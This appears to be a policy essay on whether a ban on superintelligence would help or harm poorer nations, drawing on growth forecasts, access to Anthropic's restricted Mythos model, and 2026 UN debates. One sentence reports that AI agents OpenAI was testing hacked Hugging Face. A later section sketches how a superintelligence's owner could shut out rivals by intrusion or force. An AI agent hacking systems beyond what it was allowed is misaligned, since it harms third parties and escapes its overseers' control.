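In a reply to a reader, Barnett argues that narrow AI could not supply the medical gains expected from general AI, because medicine depends on much more than discovery. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, since engineers also needed an industry that could supply large amounts of liquid helium. In Barnett's view, only general AI could do the many kinds of work needed to build such industries, and the abilities that make it useful for this also make it dangerous. This is a good reason to think a ban on general AI would prevent more than drug discoveries. It also implies that a country with few factories, laboratories and technicians would wait longer than others for the benefits.

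### Future generations

The calculations so far count only people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom chose this view and left the interests of future people for later work. That surprised many readers, because his best-known argument depends on how many future people there could be. In an earlier essay he estimated that humanity could spread through space and number far more than 10²³ people. If those lives count, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving billions of lives through faster progress.

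One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how the best delay would change if people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations. If the risk from launching is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6. In every case the reader tried, the sacrifice postponed the launch by at least four years. If people would give up half of their expected lifespan, the delay would be at least 28 years.

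Barnett rejects appeals to the distant future. People cannot predict the effects of a housing policy over 30 years, so Barnett sees no reason to trust forecasts about billions of years. Barnett adds that AI systems that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation of their own. Humanity's destruction would be a disaster for eight billion people, but the universe would still contain intelligent life, which it might not after an asteroid strike. This second point will persuade only people who think an AI civilisation could be worth about as much as a human one.

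Most of the children born over the next few decades will be born in poorer countries, which is a reason to take the future seriously even without counting 10²³ future people. A Nigerian couple who hope to have children have a stake in human survival that a count of their own remaining years leaves out. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long for superintelligence, and that the two concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true of living relatives, but it doesn't cover those not yet born.

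### Risk without consent

The patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation, but a few companies or governments would decide whether to develop superintelligence, and everyone would be subject to the result.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes this the centre of his criticism in *Full speed ahead!*. He complains that Bostrom's paper counts people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. If you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, he writes, most would think the question mad. He also objects that the paper contains nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, but he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a permanent ban.

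Bostrom has answered similar objections from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that he was working out the implications of the person-affecting view as one element of a more complicated ethics, and that it is not his overall position. He agreed that the patient should make the final decision, but said that someone else can still analyse the options. He added that the processes that settle the matter will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the practical task is to work out which way to nudge them.

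This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result without asking. Another reader illustrated the difference with a variation on the now-or-never model, in which a launch is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as with a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, yet almost anybody would call this launch monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected results are equal, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. If so, a gain in average life expectancy can't settle whether a launch is fair.

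A ban also imposes a delay on people without their consent. A woman in Lagos who dies in 2040 of a cancer that AI could have cured by then never agreed to the treaty that delayed the cure. Readers of the paper disagreed over whether the treaty would have harmed her. One compared a government that halts AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another said that the cancer killed her, not the regulators, and that the lost cure was a benefit that never arrived. The surgeon comparison is imperfect because the surgeon has a treatment ready, while the ban would prevent one that nobody has invented yet. But the government would still owe people like her a justification.

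The two impositions also differ in that an extinction would leave nobody to compensate, whereas governments could lift a ban that proved unnecessary and compensate the survivors, perhaps by giving poorer countries a share of the income from AI. They could not help those who had already died.

A risk is easier to justify when the people exposed to it share in the reward. A failed launch of superintelligence would kill rich and poor alike. After a successful one, a billionaire is almost sure to get the therapies, while a labourer in Bihar may have one chance in a hundred. Developers who hurried ahead in the labourer's name would expose both to the same danger, but the labourer would be much less likely to benefit. They could partly answer this objection by guaranteeing access in advance, which would bring the labourer's chance closer to the billionaire's.

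A vote on Häggström's terms would at least give poorer nations real influence, since nearly half of the world's people live in them. Their people might well vote for faster AI development, given how hopeful Nigerians and Indians are about AI in surveys.

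## Growth forecasts and access to the strongest models: does a ban or a race lock in the leaders?

A poor country's share of AI's benefits depends partly on how far ahead the leading countries get. Either a ban or a race might keep today's leaders ahead. Economists have forecast growth only for a world without a ban.

### What poor countries might gain without a ban

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) how much AI would raise output over ten years. They took a productivity gain for one benchmark country and scaled it for each region:

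gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) / (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do, about 60 per cent in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can get the chips, models and data it needs, and lower if it can't. A country half as exposed and half as prepared as the benchmark country would therefore get a quarter of the benchmark's productivity gain, even with full access. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy to add the effects of trade and investment.

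| Region | Rise in output after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Suppose an American has an income of $80,000 and a Malawian $800, a ratio of 100 to 1. In the high case the American gains $4,320 a year and the Malawian about $22, and the ratio rises to nearly 103. The $22 leaves the Malawian better off than without AI, which matters most to someone who judges by welfare, but someone who worries about lock-in will care that the ratio has grown.

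These figures assume that every region has full access. Cerutti and colleagues also modeled a case in which export restrictions and chip shortages halve the productivity gain in every poorer region except China. Those regions' output gains fall by about one percentage point, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. The gap would narrow but not close if each poorer country matched the infrastructure and skills of the best-prepared country in its group.

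The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) estimates in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could add about two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific. After ten years, that would make the region's economy about a fifth larger than it would otherwise have been, many times the gain that Cerutti and colleagues expect for China or emerging Asia. UNDP still fears that AI could end the long period in which many poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones.

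The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) describes three scenarios in which AI adds 0.6, 1 or about 1.9 percentage points a year to global productivity growth until 2039. The Bank applies the same gains to rich and poor countries, an assumption it calls especially optimistic for the poorer ones. A White House report puts estimates of AI's effect on world output between 1 and 45 per cent, according to *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026).

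Economists agree more about who would gain most. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, expect poorer countries to benefit less because they have few knowledge-intensive services, such as finance, where AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, reaches a similar conclusion about the short run.

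A government cannot use any of these forecasts to work out how much growth a ban would lose, because they do not separate the gains from existing models from the gains that need better ones. The World Bank notes that the optimistic estimates assume AI will keep improving, so they would probably not hold under a ban. Wider use of existing models might still deliver much of the growth in the lower estimates. The forecasts also barely cover a system that could do most of the mental work people do. Such a system would make the history behind them a poor guide.

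### How automation can take work away from poor countries

Many countries have grown richer by doing work for less than it costs elsewhere. If sewing a shirt costs $20 in Germany and $1 in Bangladesh, and shipping it to Germany costs $2, a clothing brand saves $17 by buying from Bangladesh. But if a machine in Germany can sew the shirt for $2, the Bangladeshi shirt costs more, at $3, although the worker still costs less than the machine. Even if the worker were unpaid, the Bangladeshi shirt would only match the machine's price.

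Investment tends to follow the orders. Automated factories need engineers, reliable power and customers more than cheap labour, and rich countries have more of all three. If new factories are built there, workers in Bangladesh have less machinery to work with, which holds down their wages. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 60 per cent of Bangladesh's garment jobs by 2030. Alonso and colleagues (2022), cited by Cerutti and colleagues, found that better robots could shrink the economies of developing countries, especially if the robots replaced unskilled workers.

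Cerutti and colleagues' own results suggest that rich countries may not draw in much of the world's money. AI leads rich countries to invest more, which would normally make them borrow more from abroad. But it also makes their health care, education and other local services cheaper, which weakens their currencies and helps their exporters. This second effect is larger, so they borrow slightly less. The weaker dollar would still hurt garment exporters in Bangladesh by making their shirts more expensive in America. Cerutti and colleagues do not model unemployment, and they base exposure on jobs, which may understate what robots can do.

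Office work faces similar pressure. The World Bank reports that customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15 per cent more productive with an AI assistant. If the number of calls stays the same, employers will need about 13 per cent fewer agents. Schellekens (2025) adds in *The Next Great Divergence* that rich governments can pay to retrain people who lose such jobs, while countries like Viet Nam and the Philippines have less money to do so.

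The World Bank nevertheless thinks poorer countries have less to fear from AI than rich ones. Its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. Generative AI could also make people more productive in another 16.2 per cent of jobs, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. Cerutti and colleagues start from the same fact, that most people in poor countries do work AI can't yet do, but conclude that these countries will gain less. Both can be right, though losing even a small number of call-centre and factory jobs may matter more than the percentages suggest, because such jobs have been a common way out of poverty.

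A ban would only partly protect this way out. Existing models can already answer customers' calls, and MIRI's draft would let companies keep using them. A ban would do more for accountants and programmers in India, whose work may be safe from existing models but not from the ones that would follow without a ban.

### Who gets the chips and the strongest models

In mid-2025 low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and all developing countries together had less than a quarter, according to the World Bank. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). Irwin and colleagues point out that countries without advanced chips have to rent them from countries that have them, and that the governments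 of those countries have legal authority over the machines. Renting is cheaper than building a data centre, but a foreign government can stop it.

It can also cut off access to the models themselves. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because in tests the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026). Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software. AIEONME, which publishes papers on AI strategy, found no organisation from the Global South among the twelve partners Anthropic named.

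British banks were next in line for access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in mid-April. Indian payment companies were also asking for access, according to *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos*, and Anthropic asked One97, which runs the payment app Paytm, what it would do with the model. Indian companies had reason to hurry, because anyone with a similar model could use it to look for weaknesses in their systems.

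Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the company would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India*, published in early June 2026, confirms that selected Indian organisations were among them. So at least one poorer nation got access, about two months after the first partners. The other countries listed in Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* are all rich, among them Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The list includes no low-income or African country.

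Countries without access still benefited indirectly. Anthropic says the early partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and a bank in Lagos that uses the repaired software is safer once it installs the updates. Rich countries also had trouble getting access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was not in the programme at its launch, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*.

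American export controls later made the next version, Mythos 5, temporarily unavailable. Before the controls ended, Anthropic restored access first to a group of American organisations, with the government's approval. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version that is still open only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science users.

Anthropic had a safety reason for choosing its partners, so the episode doesn't show that it meant to hold poorer countries back. But if models become more dangerous as they grow more capable, companies will have good reason to restrict more of them. People in poor countries can still buy the models that companies sell to everyone, but without a ban, an American company and the American government would decide whether they got the strongest ones.

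### What a ban would freeze

If governments adopted MIRI's draft treaty now, the leading companies would keep every model they had trained and could go on selling access without fear of a newcomer training a better one. The United States and China would keep most of the world's AI chips, though in monitored data centres. China would also keep its AI patents, nearly 70 per cent of the world total by UNDP's count. Patents usually last 20 years, so a halt of several decades would outlast them, but private models and trade secrets do not expire.

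Most poor countries would give up little by promising not to build a leading model of their own. The National (2026) reports that the World Bank does not consider this a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries. The Bank advises them to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs and only later move towards advanced AI. MIRI's caps would allow much of the adopting and adapting but block the last step, which matters more to India than to Malawi.

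In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, tells developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. That is odd advice, since developing countries would be doomed too. But the small, cheap tools that Gill recommends would mostly remain available under a ban, so a government could support a ban and still follow the rest of the Bank's strategy.

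A poor country would lose more from the end of new open-weight models, which are free and have usually caught up with the leading private models within about a year. Cerutti and colleagues saw DeepSeek's model as a hopeful sign for countries that were behind, because it reportedly needed less computing power and fewer advanced chips than its rivals. Under MIRI's caps, the gap between free and private models would stay as it was when the ban began.

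The freeze would matter most for models that companies hadn't released. IT Voice, an Indian technology site, reports Anthropic's estimate that rivals would match Mythos within six to twelve months. Without a ban, access to such abilities might depend on Anthropic for only a year or so. Under a ban, nobody else could train such a model, and Anthropic's choice of partners could determine who has access for decades. A poorer country would face fewer attackers but would have to ask Anthropic, or the governments that ran the treaty, for the best defences.

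On the other hand, the leaders would give up the most growth. If a ban removed the same share of every region's gain in Cerutti and colleagues' high case, the United States would lose twice as large a share of its economy as low-income countries would. The Malawian in the earlier example would forgo at most $22 a year and the American at most $4,320. On those forecasts, a race widens the income gap and a ban prevents AI from widening it further, but that doesn't help someone who lives on $800 a year and needs the $22.

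A halt might also give poorer countries time to catch up in using AI. Schellekens cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new inventions have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, while the gap in how much people use them has grown. AI seems to fit this pattern. It reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. But in many low-income countries only about 5 per cent of people use it, compared with two in three in some rich ones.

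If models stopped improving, poor countries could extend electricity, internet connections and training without the leaders moving further ahead in the meantime. But a halt could also hurt them, since a better model might understand Chichewa speech well enough for people who can't read to use it. The effect would depend on whether infrastructure or the models were the bigger obstacle. In the field trials in clinics and schools, the model was often not the bigger obstacle.

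### Could the first superintelligence shut everyone else out?

Some supporters of a ban expect a race to end in a far more lasting lock-in. They assume for the sake of argument that developers manage to control the superintelligence they build, since otherwise everybody loses. Its owner could then invent medicines, machines and weapons faster than all its rivals together. The owner would want to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence, because a second one would end its advantage and might be dangerous. It could do this by breaking into rival data centres, buying up the chips or threatening force.

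A country without nuclear weapons can still invent everything else, but a country without superintelligence might find that others had already invented whatever it tried to invent, and that it could get only the technology they were willing to sell. On this view, a race gives one or two rich nations the power to decide whether poorer nations ever catch up.

The argument depends on how long the first owner's lead would last and how fast AI would improve during it. If the nearest rival is six months behind and the ability of AI systems doubles once a year, the leader's system is only about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's, and six months is too short to build many factories or weapons. If ability doubles every month because AI has taken over AI research, the same lead makes the leader's system 64 times as capable. It is therefore reasonable to fear that someone would gain permanent control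 if one expects a sudden acceleration, and to doubt it if one expects steady progress.

The owner might also share the technology, because it would profit from healthy and prosperous customers. But poorer nations would then depend on its goodwill, and they would have little to offer in return if machines could do their people's work.

A ban would postpone this danger without removing it. The United States and China would have most of the chips when the ban ended, and under MIRI's draft only they could vote on ending it. They would probably be the first to build a superintelligence, whether in 2030 or 2050. The delay would help poorer nations avoid being shut out only if they used it to win firm rights to a say or a share.

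### What evidence would decide

Developments in 2027 should show whether followers can still catch up. If Anthropic's estimate is right, other companies will have matched Mythos by about the middle of the year. If one of them lets anyone download its model, that would suggest that a race spreads even the strongest abilities quickly, and that a ban would do more than a race to keep the leaders ahead. It would also make a model as capable as the one Anthropic considered too dangerous to release available to anyone, which supporters of a ban want to prevent. If every developer restricts such models instead, the race will shut poorer nations out even without a ban.

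Data on jobs and investment would test the argument about wages. The argument would be stronger if call centres in the Philippines cut staff while their customers bought more AI, or if clothing brands moved orders from Bangladesh to automated factories closer to home. National growth figures are harder to interpret. The IMF reported in October 2026 that 32 economies produced 95 per cent of the world's growth, down from 54 in April. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) explains that this reflects both the AI boom and the war in the Middle East, which has affected oil prices. Low-income countries that import energy and supply nothing to the AI industry have suffered from both.

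Researchers could also measure how much a freeze would harm poor people. They could give some clinics or schools the newest model and others a model two years older, with the same training and support for both. Most trials so far have compared AI with no AI, so they can't measure how much people would lose if models stopped improving. If the older model did nearly as well, those clinics and schools would lose little from a ban for now. A large difference would strengthen the critics' case.

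No trial could show whether a superintelligence would give its owner a permanent lead, and by the time anyone knew, it might be too late for other countries to respond. Governments could watch the gap between the leading models and their nearest followers for an early warning. They would need to measure that gap by what the models can do, since a six-month lead could become far more valuable without getting longer.

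## The 2026 United Nations dialogue: what poorer nations have asked for

At meetings in Geneva, Shanghai and New York in 2026, the governments of poorer nations asked for computing power, money, training and a say in the rules for AI. Hardly any of them discussed a ban on superintelligence, although campaigners for a ban and their critics both claim to care about poorer nations' interests.

### The Geneva dialogue

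The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. Until then, most international talks on AI had taken place in smaller groups such as the G7 and the OECD. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports just over 3,000 people and 163 national delegations. The delegates could discuss rules but not make them, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027.

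They could draw on the first findings of the UN's new panel of 40 experts, which had just been published. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. The panel also reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Poorer nations paid far more attention to this concentration of computing power than to the warning about catastrophic harm.

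Group of 77 (2026), a statement Uruguay read out for a bloc of more than 130 developing countries and China, describes AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc wanted permanent help with building skills and institutions, including technology transfer, and voluntary funding to pay for it. It also wanted the dialogue to connect countries with people who could help them, and UN bodies to work together better. In one paragraph, it endorsed safe AI and human oversight, on condition that countries got concrete support to put these principles into practice. The statement does not mention superintelligence, a pause or a ban.

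The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries run together, listed seven priorities in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), including national control over the data that companies use to train AI. It also said that talks on governing AI would be legitimate only if the Global South could take part substantively and have an equal voice.

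These requests give a fair idea of how the two groups might react to a ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Request in Geneva | Who made it | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| An equal voice in making the rules | South Centre | Only the United States and China vote on the main decisions |
| Technology transfer | Both | No duty to share technology, and a ban on publishing or teaching some research |
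| Money for computing infrastructure | Both | No fund for poorer members |
| More open-source AI | South Centre | Existing open models stay available, but new ones must stay under the training caps |
| Room for each country's own policies | Both | The same training caps everywhere |

The treaty could meet the first and third requests without weakening the caps. MIRI's earlier version gave every member a vote, and a fund would cost money without reducing safety. The other three are harder to meet, because a country allowed to set its own training limits or freely share better training methods could undo the ban.

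Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that governments were the only kind of contributor to rank capacity-building first. The others included companies, academics and civil society groups, and most of them ranked safety first. The split was therefore at least partly between governments and other contributors, not only between poor and rich countries.

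Speakers in Geneva also differed on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, speaking for itself, wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law, but the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! concluded that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. It found very little in the statements about where governments would deal with AI that threatened peace or security.

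### A different moratorium

Civil society groups from the Global South were more critical of the AI industry than their governments were. Three days before the meeting, two networks of these groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance (2026), said in a joint statement that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy. They said that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in the South supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour for training models.

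The two networks did ask for a prohibition. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, quotes their demand for a global moratorium on selling or using AI that puts human rights at high risk. Their examples are remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, all of which can run on existing narrow AI. MIRI's draft would do almost the reverse, restricting the training of new general models while mostly leaving people free to use old ones. A government could adopt either measure without the other.

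The networks also want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reason similarly, but the networks' five headline demands do not include such a ban. They want a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries, tighter control of companies, fairer rules on data and an end to what they call AI extractivism. They also want rich and poor countries to have "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law.

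### China's new organisation

Eleven days after the Geneva meeting began, China opened its annual AI conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. The founders include Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and Chinese officials describe the organization as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation.

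China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, as well as centres to help regional groups such as the African Union use AI. The places come to about eight a year for each of some 130 countries, so these countries probably benefit much more from the open models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download.

Nothing in the announced plans would limit how capable AI becomes. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the government-run website China.org.cn, argues that powerful states have often used nuclear safety and non-proliferation as pretexts for keeping technology from others, and that the same is now happening with AI. The commentary is not official policy, but a government that wanted to persuade poorer nations to accept a ban on superintelligence would be unlikely to encourage that comparison.

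Some visitors to Shanghai had similar doubts about early rules. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," said Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He thought countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

Few governments seem to think they are choosing sides. Kazakhstan helped found China's organisation in July, just after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that secures supplies of chips and minerals. In September, Kazakhstan's president signed an appeal by Finland and Norway for stronger control of the most advanced AI.

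### Calls for "pacing" in September

Slowing AI down had become a more respectable idea by the time world leaders met in New York in September. On 28 July, prominent staff at the leading American companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the government to help build tools for slowing development, in case that became necessary. Then AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The UN panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". In September António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, according to Aguirre.

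The Finnish and Norwegian appeal is the closest a group of governments has come to endorsing restraint. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before they release a model. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. It does not ask anyone to stop development, but an institution with those powers could enforce a ban if governments later wanted one, and it would be open to more states than MIRI's two-member council.

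Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. About three-quarters of the countries are rich. South Africa signed, but Kenya was the only signatory from the World Bank's poorer income groups. To address one of poorer nations' worries, the signatories promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

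Pakistan came closest to giving a direct answer on restraint. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took seriously calls to pace the most advanced AI. But he added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies should not use it to control access. Dar did not reject a slowdown, and treaty drafters could try to meet his condition.

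Nigeria was much more hostile. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, who pointed to what AI could do for health care, schools and farms. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. A cap on training would conflict with that right more than with anything Nigeria asked for, since Indian companies that could hope to build large models would have to stop.

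*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments. None of the passages it quotes proposes or rejects a ban on superintelligence. Bangladesh asked for affordable technology, and the Democratic Republic of Congo supported a UN fund to build countries' AI capacity. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI rules must be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A ban drawn up by two governments would not meet that condition, even if it worked well.

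Congo and South Africa mentioned their minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it some bargaining power, though much less than Taiwan has from making advanced chips or the Netherlands has from making the machines that produce them. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate, said 128 delegations had raised AI that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News.

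### Do rich countries want a ban and poor ones oppose it?

None of the governments described here, rich or poor, has asked for a ban on superintelligence. Most people calling for one are scientists and campaigners in rich countries, and critics sometimes write as if those countries' governments also wanted a ban.

The United States, the richest country with a leading AI industry, is among the countries most opposed to restraint. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. The same month, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI and called concerns about its risks a "hoax". The position of Nigeria's vice president was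 therefore closer to that of the United States than to Finland's, as was that of President Javier Milei of Argentina, who promised not to regulate AI in advance.

China supports international governance mainly to share AI more widely. It joined the Group of 77's statement in Geneva and did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. If China wanted a ban, MIRI's draft would give it a great deal of power, including a veto over most decisions. So far, Chinese diplomats have offered poorer nations access to AI and said little about limiting it.

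Britain has moved further towards restraint. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A government could sign the compact and still let its companies try to build a superintelligence, provided they kept it under control. The G20 includes few poorer nations, so most of the countries the compact would affect would have no part in negotiating it.

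The idea that rich and poor governments disagree is still partly right. The governments that most want testing and verification are mostly rich, and nearly all poorer ones put access first. But a government can want both, as Kenya and Pakistan do, and the two states whose consent a ban would need most are not asking for one.

Campaigners have tried to get around this by asking each country to act alone. Aguirre wants every government to halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself, and to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. The European Union could put real pressure on OpenAI that way, but Malawi would lose the service in its clinics and schools without having the same effect.

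### What surveys can and can't show

Governments don't always speak for their citizens, so surveys are a useful check. The Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they felt more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the typical country, 34 per cent were more concerned, 16 per cent were more excited and 42 per cent felt both equally. About half of Americans, Italians and Brazilians were more concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, so national income evidently explains only part of the difference.

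Trust in AI does vary more with national income. A University of Melbourne and KPMG study, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. Yet 70 per cent of all respondents thought AI needed regulation, so many people seem both to trust AI and to want rules for it.

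Regulation is a much weaker measure than a ban, and the earlier polls on halting or pausing AI covered only rich countries. Asking Nigerians, Indians and Bangladeshis whether they support a halt or pause would be more useful to negotiators than asking more questions about their hopes and worries.

Many international polls recruit people through online panels, which miss the about 2.2 billion people who have no internet access. The polling company Ipsos warns in its *AI Monitor* (2025) that its respondents in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole. If, for example, 40 per cent of a country is online, and 70 per cent of those people are hopeful about AI but only 40 per cent of the others are, an online poll would show 70 per cent of the country as hopeful, when the true figure is 52.

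Pew avoids most of this problem by interviewing people face to face in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. But it found that only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. People who have barely heard of AI can still have a good opinion about whether outsiders should decide their country's future, but their answers to a question about superintelligence would probably depend heavily on how the pollster explained it.

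### Why poorer nations might want restraint

Some of the case for restraint comes from poorer nations. Cecil Abungu, a researcher from Kenya, coordinates the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that these countries have their own reasons to worry about AI that can match or outperform people at economically valuable work, which is roughly general AI.

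They describe six dangers. Automation could take away the advantage of cheap labour, and AI weapons could make wars deadlier. AI could also help dictators stay in power, manipulate people on a huge scale and further marginalise local cultures. A system that nobody could control might cause catastrophe, possibly including human extinction.

Each of the first five would do more damage where a particular weakness already exists. Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020, so AI could worsen more wars there than in Europe. Weak courts and parliaments are less able to stop a ruler who uses AI to watch opponents. Abungu and colleagues also count high trust in technology as a vulnerability, because trusting people are easier to manipulate. On that view, the hopefulness that surveys find in poorer countries is partly a reason for concern. Their example of technology arriving faster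 than safeguards is Myanmar, where the share of people online rose from under 1 per cent in 2011 to about 44 per cent in 2020. Hate speech spread on the new platforms and worsened ethnic violence.

Their argument widens the case for caution, because a government can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still fear the other five dangers. But it fits less well with a ban that ends once scientists know how to control superintelligence. Five of the six dangers come from AI that does what its owners want, and a system that safely obeyed a dictator would pass a test of whether it can be controlled. A poorer nation that accepted the argument would want a treaty to require proof of safety before development resumed, but also to limit weapons and surveillance, much as the two civil society networks want, and to give its workers some protection. Abungu and colleagues urge everyone who cares about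 the Global South to use whatever influence they have over how developers build such AI, but they do not propose a ban.

That influence may be greater than it looks. An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), lists several ways countries outside the leading group could matter. Companies might train dangerous models in data centres in India or Brazil. Workers in poorer countries rate models' answers, and developers use the ratings to improve the models. Local engineers could adapt a powerful open model into something riskier. In each case the host country could regulate the work, though a company could often move it elsewhere.

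They also expect these countries to shape international rules through the arguments they adopt, as poorer nations did by insisting that public health mattered more than patents on medicines. They ask what would happen if countries of the Global South decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. Nigeria's speech in September came close to saying so. If many governments took that view, a ban would lose votes it needed, regardless of what evidence from clinics and schools showed about how much poor people would forgo.

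### Does talk of safety crowd out development?

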